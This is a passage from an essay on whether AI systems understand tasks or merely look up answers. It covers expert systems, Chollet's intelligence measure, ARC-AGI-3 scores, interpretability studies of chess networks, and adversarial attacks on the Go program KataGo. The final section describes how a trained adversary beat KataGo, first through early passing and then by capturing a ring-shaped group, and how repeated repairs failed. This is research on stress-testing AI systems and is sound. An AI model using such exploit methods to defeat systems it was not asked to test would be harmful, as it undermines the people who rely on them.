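A builder can choose a beam from a table of safe loads without knowing the physics that an engineer used to calculate the table. Chandrasekaran and Mittal (1983), in *Deep versus Compiled Knowledge Approaches to Diagnostic Problem-Solving*, argued that a medical program can work in much the same way. They distinguished deep knowledge, such as an account of how the body works and how diseases disturb it, from compiled knowledge, which links findings directly to diagnoses. If someone has derived the links from a good causal account, the program doesn't need the account to diagnose a patient.

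*Distributed Knowledge Base Systems for Diagnosis and Information Retrieval* (Chandrasekaran, 1983) outlines the argument that a compiled program can solve every diagnostic problem that a deep one can, and faster. If the compiled program fails on some diagnosis, either the causal account it was compiled from lacked the necessary knowledge, or the methods for reasoning with that account were too weak. In both cases, the deep program, which reasons from the account directly, would also have failed.

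On this argument, the tetracycline rule only needs an exception for a child whose infection is life-threatening and for whom no other drug would work. Programmers can even build some common sense into a system. MDX, a medical program built by Chandrasekaran's group, had a rule that suggested considering hepatitis if the patient had been exposed to an anaesthetic. If the record mentioned major surgery but did not mention an anaesthetic, a separate part of the program inferred that the patient had possibly received one.

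Chandrasekaran accepts that a program compiled for diagnosis cannot solve other kinds of problem. To diagnose an overheated car, a program needs links from a hot engine to its possible causes. To predict what a leaking radiator will do, it needs links in the other direction, from the leak to reduced coolant flow, and from reduced flow to a hot engine when the car is running. A mechanic who understands cars can use the same knowledge for both tasks. Someone who thinks that understanding requires the ability to answer "what if" questions could therefore accept everything Chandrasekaran and Mittal claim about diagnosis and still deny that the compiled program understands cars.

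Their claim about diagnosis is convincing if the causal account is complete for the cases the program will meet, but in practice it often isn't. Chandrasekaran says that human experts go back to causes because their compiled knowledge has gaps. Chandrasekaran, Stickler and Smith (1987), in *Structure of Medical Knowledge and Deep Reasoning*, describe how a program could do the same by supposing that a part had failed, working out how the device would then behave, and using the result to choose tests that distinguish between possible faults. *What is a deep expert system?* also recommends combining methods, since one suited to routine cases does badly on exceptional ones, and one suited to exceptional cases wastes effort on routine ones.

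The meningitis cases in the Bay Area are a harder problem because a causal account of the disease that left out the wind would fail on them, whether or not anyone had compiled it. The human expert succeeds by combining her knowledge of the disease with her knowledge of the weather. Programmers could add the wind after hearing about these cases, but they could not add every fact that might one day matter to an infection.

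Karp and Wilkins (1989), in *An Analysis of the Distinction Between Deep and Shallow Expert Systems*, also emphasized how much a program knows. They found insufficient evidence that early expert systems failed because they used simple rules, and thought the evidence showed only a general lack of knowledge. This supports the critics' complaint about narrowness, but it also suggests a remedy they may not like. A program that understands medicine might be the same kind of program as MYCIN, with far more knowledge.

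### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can produce very high skill at a task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. A high score may reflect what the developers put in, so it doesn't show that the system is intelligent. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far it has to generalise.

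Chollet's full formula averages over many tasks and weights them by importance. For a single task, the central part is

GD / (P + E),

where P is the built-in knowledge relevant to the task, E is the relevant experience, and GD is the generalisation difficulty. To find GD, we compare the shortest program that solves the training cases with the shortest one that performs well enough on the test cases. GD is the fraction of the second program that the first doesn't already supply. If the training cases include every test case, as in an endgame tablebase, nothing is missing and GD is 0. The tablebase then has no intelligence on this measure, although it plays its endings perfectly.

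Suppose two programs learn a new game to the same standard. Both have a generalization difficulty (GD) of 0.5 and 10 units of built-in knowledge, but the first needs 40 units of experience and the second needs 490. Dividing GD by the sum of knowledge and experience gives 0.5/50 = 0.01 for the first and 0.5/500 = 0.001 for the second, so the first is ten times as efficient. These numbers are invented, and nobody could calculate the real ones exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that solves a problem.

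As a rough comparison with people, a professional who played ten games of chess a day for thirty years would play about 110,000 games. AlphaZero trained on 44 million, about 400 times as many. By Chollet's standard, it is a far better player than the professional but a much less efficient learner. The comparison is a little generous to the professional because it counts only games, leaving out books, teachers, and years of earlier experience of planning and of other people.

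Chollet's definition concerns intelligence, however, and a system might understand something without being able to learn anything new. An elderly physician whose memory has become too poor for her to learn a new card game may still understand meningitis well. A gifted child who could learn chess in a week does not yet understand it. Chollet gives us a good reason to deny that a chess engine is intelligent in his sense, but not to deny that it understands chess.

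### Reckoning and judgement

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith makes a different demand, for judgement rather than "reckoning". Reckoning is his term for what computers do, whether they run old rule-based programs or modern neural networks. It can be extremely powerful, and computers are often much better at it than people. For Smith, judgement means thinking carefully, with a commitment to getting the world right, and taking responsibility for what follows. It requires treating a description of the world as something that could prove wrong when checked against the world.

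A physician who gives tetracycline to a man with cholera and sees him getting weaker should realise that choosing an antibiotic was only part of the problem. MYCIN could change its conclusions when a user gave different answers, but it had no way to detect that its questions were the wrong ones.

Smith's distinction between reckoning and judgement differs from the one between narrow and general systems. A program could answer questions about every subject and still be reckoning, and he does not expect more computing power or data alone to produce judgement. Smith draws on Haugeland's idea that understanding requires caring, and part of what he demands is just as hard to test. But we can test whether a system notices when its categories don't fit a case. Noticing this is important in medicine, where a patient may have a disease that nobody has named yet, but less so in chess, where the rules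 define the pieces.

Smith's practical worry is that people will use reckoning systems for decisions that need judgement. MYCIN's designers expected a physician to provide that judgement, and McCarthy also thought this was how the program could work without common sense.

### How far human expertise transfers

People may not meet the critics' standard either. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner some chess positions for five seconds each, then asked them to set up the pieces from memory. When the positions came from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were arranged randomly, the master did no better than the others, and all three remembered only a few.

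Chase and Simon concluded that the master did not have an unusually good memory in general, but recognised familiar groups of pieces, which were rare in random positions. Their experiment had only three players. Gobet and Simon (1996) later combined several studies in *Recall of Rapidly Presented Random Chess Positions Is a Function of Skill* and found that strong players do have a small advantage on random boards, though it is much smaller than their advantage on real positions.

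Skill at chess also seems to help little with other subjects. *Chess in Schools* (Jerrim et al., 2016) reports a trial that randomly assigned 100 English primary schools to give their pupils chess lessons or not. A year after the lessons ended, pupils at the schools that gave them were no better at mathematics than pupils at the other schools. *Medical Problem Solving* (Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, 1978) reports that even within medicine, a physician's success on one case poorly predicted success on another.

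People can also fail to use knowledge they already have. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy healthy tissue. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Few students thought of this unaided. Others had first read about a general who captured a fortress by dividing his army and sending the groups along different roads. Most of them solved the problem after a hint that the story might help, but many fewer made the connection without it.

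Chess masters have poor memory for random boards, but that is no reason to think they don't understand chess. Such results are a serious problem for the view that skill must transfer to other domains before it counts as understanding. Critics can still make the weaker claim that a chess engine has only its narrow expertise, while a chess master can also learn a card game from a page of instructions or explain why a student keeps losing.

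### Chess with different rules

Changing the rules of chess is a milder test, because the new game stays close to the old one. Tomašev and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, studied nine variants. In one, torpedo chess, a pawn can move two squares forward on any move, not only its first.

In the earlier race between White's pawn on h5 and Black's king on e5, the king is just in time to capture the new queen under standard rules. In torpedo chess, the pawn can go from h5 to h7 and then to h8, so it needs two moves instead of three and the king arrives too late. A club player can work this out within seconds of hearing the new rule, without having played a game under it.

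AlphaZero's network has no input for the rules, so a trained network would go on evaluating a pawn race as if pawns moved one square at a time, even after a rule change let them move two. The tree search would adapt better, because it could find the two-square advance that leads to a new queen once a programmer updated the list of legal moves. But it would still depend on a network trained on ordinary chess to evaluate positions further ahead.

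Tomašev and colleagues avoided this problem by training AlphaZero from scratch for each variant. It learned to play all of them very well, and the relative values of the pieces differed between variants. The experiment therefore shows that AlphaZero's training procedure can cope with new rules, but not that a trained network can. A human player would reuse almost everything from ordinary chess, but because each network started from random moves, the experiment also doesn't show how much a network could reuse.

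Human reasoning about rule changes is also limited. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, worked on the study, which began from the difficulty of predicting how a new rule will affect the game. A person can easily see that the torpedo pawn wins one particular race, but it is much harder to work out how the rule affects the opening or the value of a knight, and the retrained networks were very useful for those questions. The club player's advantage is that he can change how he thinks about the race after hearing one sentence, while AlphaZero has to be retrained.

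### Learning unfamiliar games

General-purpose AI models can take in a new rule stated in a sentence, which makes them a better test of whether machines can reason beyond one domain. Chollet designed a series of tests for this kind of learning. In the original version, a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. Players have to work out what their actions do and what the goal is, and they score higher for using fewer actions.

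People can solve all the games in the ARC-AGI-3 test. When the test came out in March 2026, the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In July the foundation reported 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5. In September its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

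The two results came from different harnesses, the software that presents the game to the model, manages the record of earlier moves and passes on the model's actions. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies. The higher one came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model has in view. OpenAI announced that its model "saturates" the test, while The Next Web ran the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). The foundation says it is not claiming that GPT-6 Astra has reached AGI, or artificial general intelligence.

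The disagreement is partly about which system took the test. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models, but if we want to know what the complete system can do, OpenAI's software is part of it, just as the tree search is part of AlphaZero. To apply Chollet's definition, we would also need to know how much help with games of this kind the engineers had built in and how much similar material was in the model's training data, and neither percentage measures that. Still, even the lower score makes it hard to argue that machines can learn only the tasks their designers prepared them for.

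## Evidence on whether the answers are looked up or worked out

A chess engine can't take up a new game as these models do, but within chess it may still work out its moves rather than look them up. Part of the question can be answered with arithmetic, and experiments inside chess networks help with the rest.

### How much of chess fits in a table

The largest complete endgame tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. The Syzygy tables, finished in 2018, hold results for about 4.2 × 10^14 positions in roughly 18 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. An older set that records the distance to checkmate takes about 140 terabytes. Going from six pieces to seven multiplied the number of positions by more than a hundred.

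The computer scientist John Tromp estimated how many legal chess positions there are by drawing random positions from a larger set, whose size he could calculate, and checking what share were legal. His estimate is about 4.8 × 10^44. The tables therefore cover

(4.2 × 10^14) / (4.8 × 10^44) ≈ 10^−30

of the game. Storing the rest just as compactly would take about 10^30 more hard drives. At 0.7 kilograms each, they would weigh about a third as much as the Sun.

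Most legal positions would never come up in a sensible game, but even if only one in 10^20 did, that would leave about ten billion times as many positions as the seven-piece tables hold. An engine can use stored answers at the start of a game, where an opening book covers moves that players have repeated thousands of times, and at the end, where a tablebase covers positions with few pieces. For most of the moves in between, it needs some other method.

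### A strong player with no search

A neural network could rely on memory without a complete table by storing a great many positions and treating each new one like the most similar one it has stored. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network can play without help from an outside search program.

Researchers took 10 million games that people had played on Lichess and used Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess engines, to evaluate every legal move in about 530 million positions. This produced 15.3 billion labelled moves and took the equivalent of 24 years of computing on a single processor. Each label was Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after that move, sorted into one of 128 ranges. A neural network was then trained to predict the label from the position and the move. To play a game, the program uses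 the network to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate.

The largest network had 270 million weights and reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, where a solution counted only if every move was right. AlphaZero solved 95.6 per cent with a tree search and 56.1 per cent with its policy network alone.

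Exact lookup can explain very little of this performance. In a test set drawn from other Lichess games, 14.7 per cent of the positions also appeared in the training data, mostly positions from the first few moves. Among the puzzles, the share was 1.33 per cent.

The size of the networks is further evidence that the answers are worked out. The smallest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on the full dataset had 9 million weights. At 32 bits per weight, that is 288 million bits, or about half a bit for each training position. Recording which of two moves is better takes one bit, and a typical position has about 30 legal moves. Yet this network solved 88.9 per cent of the puzzles.

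Ruoss and colleagues conclude that memorisation cannot explain the results. They are right that storing individual positions cannot, but a network could still learn thousands of rules of thumb about common patterns and apply them to positions it has never seen. The test positions came from the same website as the training positions, so their patterns would have appeared in training too.

Another comparison weakly suggests that the network works in stages. Ruoss and colleagues trained several networks with the same number of weights but different numbers of layers. Each layer transforms the output of the one before, so a network with more layers can carry out a calculation with more steps. The network with two layers solved 54.7 per cent of the puzzles, and the one with sixteen solved 81.3 per cent. Extra layers would help a network that calculates its answers in steps, but they can also make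 a network better at learning patterns. Performance did not rise steadily with the number of layers, since the network with four did worse than the one with two.

The largest network still had clear weaknesses. Its rating against other programs was only 2,299, while Stockfish reached 2,713 with the time limit used to label the data. The network may have rated lower against programs than against people partly because people often resign lost games that a program would keep playing. Programs may also punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network also received only the current position, so it could not tell when a position was about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. Ruoss and colleagues added a separate check for this.

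When several moves all led to a near-certain win, the network gave them almost the same score and sometimes switched from one winning plan to another without finishing the game. In these cases, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish confirm the win and choose among the network's top five moves. The network therefore had some help from a chess engine that uses search in the games that produced its rating, but only after it had reached an overwhelming position.

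### Reading chess concepts from AlphaZero

To find out what a network does with a position, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes the board. Each of the 20 main layers in AlphaZero's network produces 16,384 of them, and none is labeled with its meaning. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for familiar chess concepts in these activations.

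They defined a concept as any rule that turns a position into a number. Some concepts were simple, such as whether the player has two bishops. Others came from the handwritten evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine, and included the safety of the king and the total score. McGrath and colleagues calculated each concept's value for about 100,000 positions from human games, then trained a probe to predict that value from one layer's activations. For a concept that takes many values, the probe was a weighted sum,

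g(z) = w · z + b,

where z is the list of activations, w a list of weights and b a constant. The training pushed most of the weights to zero, so the probe had to rely on a small part of the layer.

They scored these probes on new positions with a measure called r², which is 1 if every prediction is exactly right and 0 if the predictions are no better than always guessing the average. Suppose the true values in four positions are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the probe is wrong by 0.5 each time. Its squared errors add up to 1. Always guessing the average, 1.5, would give a total of 5, so r² is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

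A probe could score well just because the concept is easy to read from the board itself. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on the network's input and on the activations of an untrained network. For many concepts, both of these probes scored low, while probes on the trained network did much better. Most of the improvement began after about 32,000 of the million training steps.

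The longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), reports that probes predicted Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. Probes could also predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, with accuracy that rose from layer to layer. Such a threat depends on what the opponent could do, so this result suggests that the network works out at least some consequences of possible moves. Other concepts, especially ones about pawns, were hard to find.

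McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In 12 of these the prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for such captures, because Stockfish's search will find them. The probe's prediction apparently differed from the formula because AlphaZero's network already represents these captures.

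### What decoding cannot show

A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues accept that their method finds correlations, not causes.

A probe may also detect a feature that often occurs with the concept rather than the concept itself. For example, a probe for threats of checkmate might respond to kings with few escape squares. Testing it on new positions from similar games would not expose the mistake, because kings threatened with checkmate would usually have few escape squares there too.

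The most direct test would be to change one fact about the position and see whether the network's move changes, but in chess, changing one fact often changes others. Suppose Black's queen stands between the black king and a white rook. Moving the queen to a square where White can't capture it also puts the king in check. Researchers can instead leave the board alone and alter the network's activations. If the move changes when they alter the activations that seem to represent the capture, but not when they make similar alterations elsewhere, the network probably uses that information. The main risk is that the alteration puts the network into a state that no real position would produce, so researchers need to compare its effect with that of other alterations of similar size.

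### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

McGrath's group looked for concepts that people had already named. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the same kind of network for ideas new to human players.

They began with the tree search. In a given position, it prefers one line of play and examines others that turn out worse. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separated the preferred line from a rejected one, so that

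v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the two lines. Many directions would do this, and they chose one that used as few activations as possible. They then kept only directions that fitted activations from AlphaZero's own games better than activations from human games. Each direction also had to pass a teaching test, in which another network learned from positions that illustrated it.

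Schut and colleagues tested the method on strategic themes that chess players already recognise. They shifted AlphaZero's activations slightly along a theme's direction and gave it puzzles on that theme. It solved more of them, and the gain was largest for directions that had done well on new positions. At least for these themes, the directions affected the choice of move.

Four grandmasters took part in the study of the new ideas, one rated between 2,600 and 2,700 and the others between 2,700 and 2,800. Each solved puzzles on three or four ideas, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same ideas. A preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives the scores as percentages, from which the numbers of puzzles can be calculated.

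| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then brought it back to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's position. In one important line, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game. This exchange would have failed with the pawn on its original square. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this idea beforehand and two of four afterwards.

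All four players improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. There was no control group, so some of the gain may have come from practice with an unusual kind of puzzle or from an easier second set. Answers counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move, and the players sometimes mentioned that move in their notes but chose another.

People can also learn general principles from tablebases, so they can learn something from a system's moves that the system itself doesn't represent. This study is relevant to lookup because Schut and colleagues selected the examples using a direction in the network's activations that grouped different positions calling for a similar plan. Seeing some of these positions seems to have helped strong players with the others. A list of separate positions and answers would not contain this grouping.

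### Look-ahead inside Leela

A system could group positions by plan and still choose a move by its general appearance. A player who works out a move also uses information about what will happen afterwards. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for such information in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, with tree search switched off.

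This version of Leela is a transformer, the type of network also used for language models. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and its 15 layers pass information between the squares. Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because simple rules of thumb were unlikely to solve them.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice before any piece has moved.

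The researchers tested this with activation patching. They first made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that spoiled Leela's solution but had little effect on the weaker network's choice. They then ran Leela on the original board, but replaced one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered board. If this made the right move much less likely, the replaced activations must have carried information that Leela needed.

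The researchers measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right move. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations for the third half-move's target square, h4 in the example, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. A drop of that size multiplies the odds by about 0.15, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect in each puzzle among the squares with no special role averaged only 0.55.

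Jenner and colleagues next examined how this information reaches the first move. In a transformer, components called attention heads control how much each square takes in from every other square. One head in the twelfth layer often carried information from the target square of the third half-move to the target square of the first. The researchers deleted only this connection by setting a single number to zero, a technique called ablation. In more than 10 per cent of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Deleting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

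Other heads followed the way particular pieces move, such as "knight heads", which mainly linked squares a knight's move apart. When a puzzle's third half-move was by a knight, the researchers stopped the knight heads from carrying information out of the square where the knight would land. They did the same with bishops and rooks, using longer puzzles that continued after the third half-move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, made little difference. This is good evidence that Leela uses the consequences of a future move as well as the move itself.

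Finally, a probe predicted the target square of the third half-move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. A decoding result alone does not show that a network uses the information, but here the information was on the squares that the other experiments had shown to affect the choice of move.

The findings apply to a selected set of difficult puzzles, all of which Leela had solved. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent replied by moving to the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They also examined only the best line of play, so they could not tell whether the network compares several lines, as a search does.

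Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied longer lines of play in the same network. He found information about the fifth and seventh half-moves, which are the player's own third and fourth moves, so "seven moves ahead" means about four moves by one side. Probes predicted the seventh half-move poorly, though better than with an untrained network, so it seems to be near the limit of what Leela represents.

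He also found evidence that Leela represents more than one line. In 609 puzzles with two promising continuations, altering the squares that mattered for one of them often made the network choose the other. Representing several lines is closer to search than following one, but it falls well short of the systematic comparison in an engine's tree search.

The mechanism varied with the type of position. The head in the twelfth layer mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the first move went to and the player's next move went elsewhere. When all three half-moves went to different squares, no single head had a strong effect. In those positions, many heads may contribute to the computation, or Leela may depend less on looking ahead.

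Probing and patching gave different results for the opponent's replies, the second and fourth half-moves. Probes detected information about these moves, but patching their squares had little direct effect unless the player's own moves involved the same squares. The network may contain this information without using it to choose a move, or it may use it in a way that patching one square at a time can't detect. Because of the second possibility, a negative result from patching is weaker evidence than a positive one.

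### Correct moves lost in the last layer

A network could look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues found many cases of this in Leela using the logit lens, which shows the move a network would choose if its calculation stopped early. They took the activations after each layer, removed the contributions of all later layers, and passed the result to the part of the network that chooses a move.

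The moves improved with depth, but not steadily. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the version with no layers was rated 351, and the rating rose to about 1,000 after a third of the layers. It then changed little until the last few layers. The version that stopped one layer early was rated 1,670, and the full network 2,268.

In many other puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the right first move highest, but the full network played something else. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They kept only puzzles in which Leela could finish the winning line once it was started, meaning that the full network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent when the correct moves before it had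 been played.

The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3 per cent Leela chose a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate. In 97 per cent of cases, Leela's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move its policy preferred.

Look-ahead still supported the right answer in the forgotten puzzles, although the network gave another move a higher probability. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles to test whether look-ahead had failed and an early layer had found the solution by luck. Patching the target square of the third half-move again had an unusually large effect. A probe predicted that half-move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in the solved puzzles. In one checkmate puzzle, deleting the single connection in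 the twelfth layer cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

In 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last step that passes information between squares. The rest of the final layer, which processes each square separately, then lowered its rank.

To find out what the late layers favoured, the researchers measured how the moves preferred at each layer would change features such as the safety of the king. For each feature c, they calculated

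Δc = Σ p(m) × (change in c after move m),

where p(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. Suppose a quiet move raises king safety by 20 points and a sacrifice lowers it by 50. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a preference of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 50 = −1. If a later layer gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the figure rises to 13. In Leela, early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and the late layers moved towards safety.

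To test whether the shift towards safety caused the lost solutions or only accompanied them, the researchers weakened the shift by altering the network's activations, a technique called steering. The best setting acted on the second-last layer and made the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. With this change, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles of all kinds, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, which raised its overall score from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent. Random changes of the same size helped much less.

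The experiment strongly supports the idea that a preference for safe play overrides solutions the network has already found. But with steering, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had got right before, so steering must do more than recover lost solutions. It may make the network favor riskier moves in general, which helps because so many puzzles depend on a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues tested steering on only one network, and they measured safety with Stockfish's formulas, which may not match Leela's own features.

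Leela is trained to match the results of a tree search, so the network might have learned its preference for safe moves from that search. Sandmann and colleagues ran the same search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the correct move, so the training target would have been right if these positions had come up. A preference for safety probably helps the network in ordinary games but misleads it in rare positions that call for a sacrifice. Removing the last layer would be a poor remedy, because that layer adds almost 600 rating points.

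The complete engine does find the correct moves in forgotten puzzles if it searches long enough, although the last layer makes the search take longer. On the polyphonic account, the network's look-ahead has only a weak influence on its choice of move in these puzzles. A wrong move therefore doesn't prove that a network failed to work out the right one.

### How much of each system is lookup

A program that plays from an endgame tablebase only looks up answers very fast, though another program had to work them out beforehand. MYCIN's individual rules were stored, but it used them to put together advice for each patient. Deep Blue is the clearest case of working answers out. It was very fast, but it used lookup only for its opening book and some stored endings.

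Learned networks such as AlphaZero and Leela can use exact lookup in at most a small share of positions. Calling such a network a compressed table because it turns every position into an answer doesn't distinguish retrieving an answer from calculating one, since a pocket calculator is a compressed table of sums in the same sense. The experiments on Leela do distinguish the two. In many difficult puzzles, its choice depends on information about future moves, and blocking that information makes it less likely to choose the right move.

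The causal evidence for look-ahead comes from Leela. The evidence for AlphaZero comes from probes and the tests with strategic themes. Its training was similar to Leela's, so similar mechanisms are likely but not certain. Both complete engines add a tree search, which works out consequences in every position, however the network reached its first guess. It is still unknown how often the networks look ahead in ordinary positions, where a familiar pattern may be enough.

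## What failures in unusual cases show

Mistakes are the main evidence for the claim that narrow expert systems only exploit correlations, but a wrong move doesn't prove that a program lacks an internal model. Critics point to programs that achieve expert results but fail at something a beginner, or at least a careful amateur, finds easy.

A failure in an unusual case has three possible explanations. Suppose a chess network misjudges a race between a pawn and a king. It may have no model of the race and judge only by whether the king looks far away. It may have a model with gaps, such as one that compares distances correctly except at the edge of the board. Or it may have compared the distances correctly while some other mechanism decided the move. The wrong move looks the same in each case, so to tell them apart we need to know what triggers the failure and what corrects it.

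### A ring of stones in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills an opposing group's last liberty captures it. When two groups surround each other, the one that runs out of liberties first is usually captured, so players have to count liberties correctly.

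KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for its weaknesses by training a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could get the output of KataGo's network for any position but had no access to the network's weights.

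A game of Go ends when both players pass, and Wang and colleagues' first adversary won by getting KataGo's network to pass when the computer scoring rules favoured the adversary. After they added a rule against early passing, this adversary lost 1,000 games out of 1,000. They then trained another adversary, using about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounded and captured it.

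| Positions KataGo's search visited per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million, it needs more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary can beat KataGo, yet it plays so badly that amateurs beat it.

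Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong player, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its method without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the method against several Go programs trained by separate teams.

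In games it lost this way, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. In *Ars Technica article about go*, the forum user luigi quotes a possible explanation from David Wu, KataGo's main developer. Wu suggests, in simplified terms, that the network judges a group by starting at one stone and counting liberties along the group in every direction until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the network would go round again and count the same liberties several times.

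A ring with five liberties will lose the race against a surrounding enemy group with eight. But if the network goes round the ring twice when counting, it gets ten liberties and predicts that the ring will win. Wu estimates that such a procedure gives the right answer in more than 99.9 per cent of natural positions, so training does little to replace it.

If Wu is right, "only correlation" describes the fault poorly, because the network would be counting what decides the race, but with a procedure that fails on one shape. An experiment inside KataGo gives this some support. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one and broke it in the other. The network's activations were similar through layer 25, but a few differed sharply in layer 26. That points to a specific fault rather than a general one, although it doesn't confirm that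 the fault is double counting.

Search helps less than one might expect, probably because the capture takes many moves to prepare. Until the search reaches the capture, it relies on the network's evaluations of positions that still contain the ring, and those evaluations have the same error.

### Repairs that did not last

If the gap in KataGo's play came from a lack of training on the trick, more training should close it. In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games from positions in which the trick was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new KataGo, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired program, it won 47 per cent of 400 games, even with KataGo again searching 4,096 positions per move.

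Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued this contest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. A new adversary won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits. Its win rate fell to 27 per cent when KataGo searched sixteen times as many positions, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training, but another adversary then won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. The new rings were larger or had different stones inside them, but people found them no harder to deal with.

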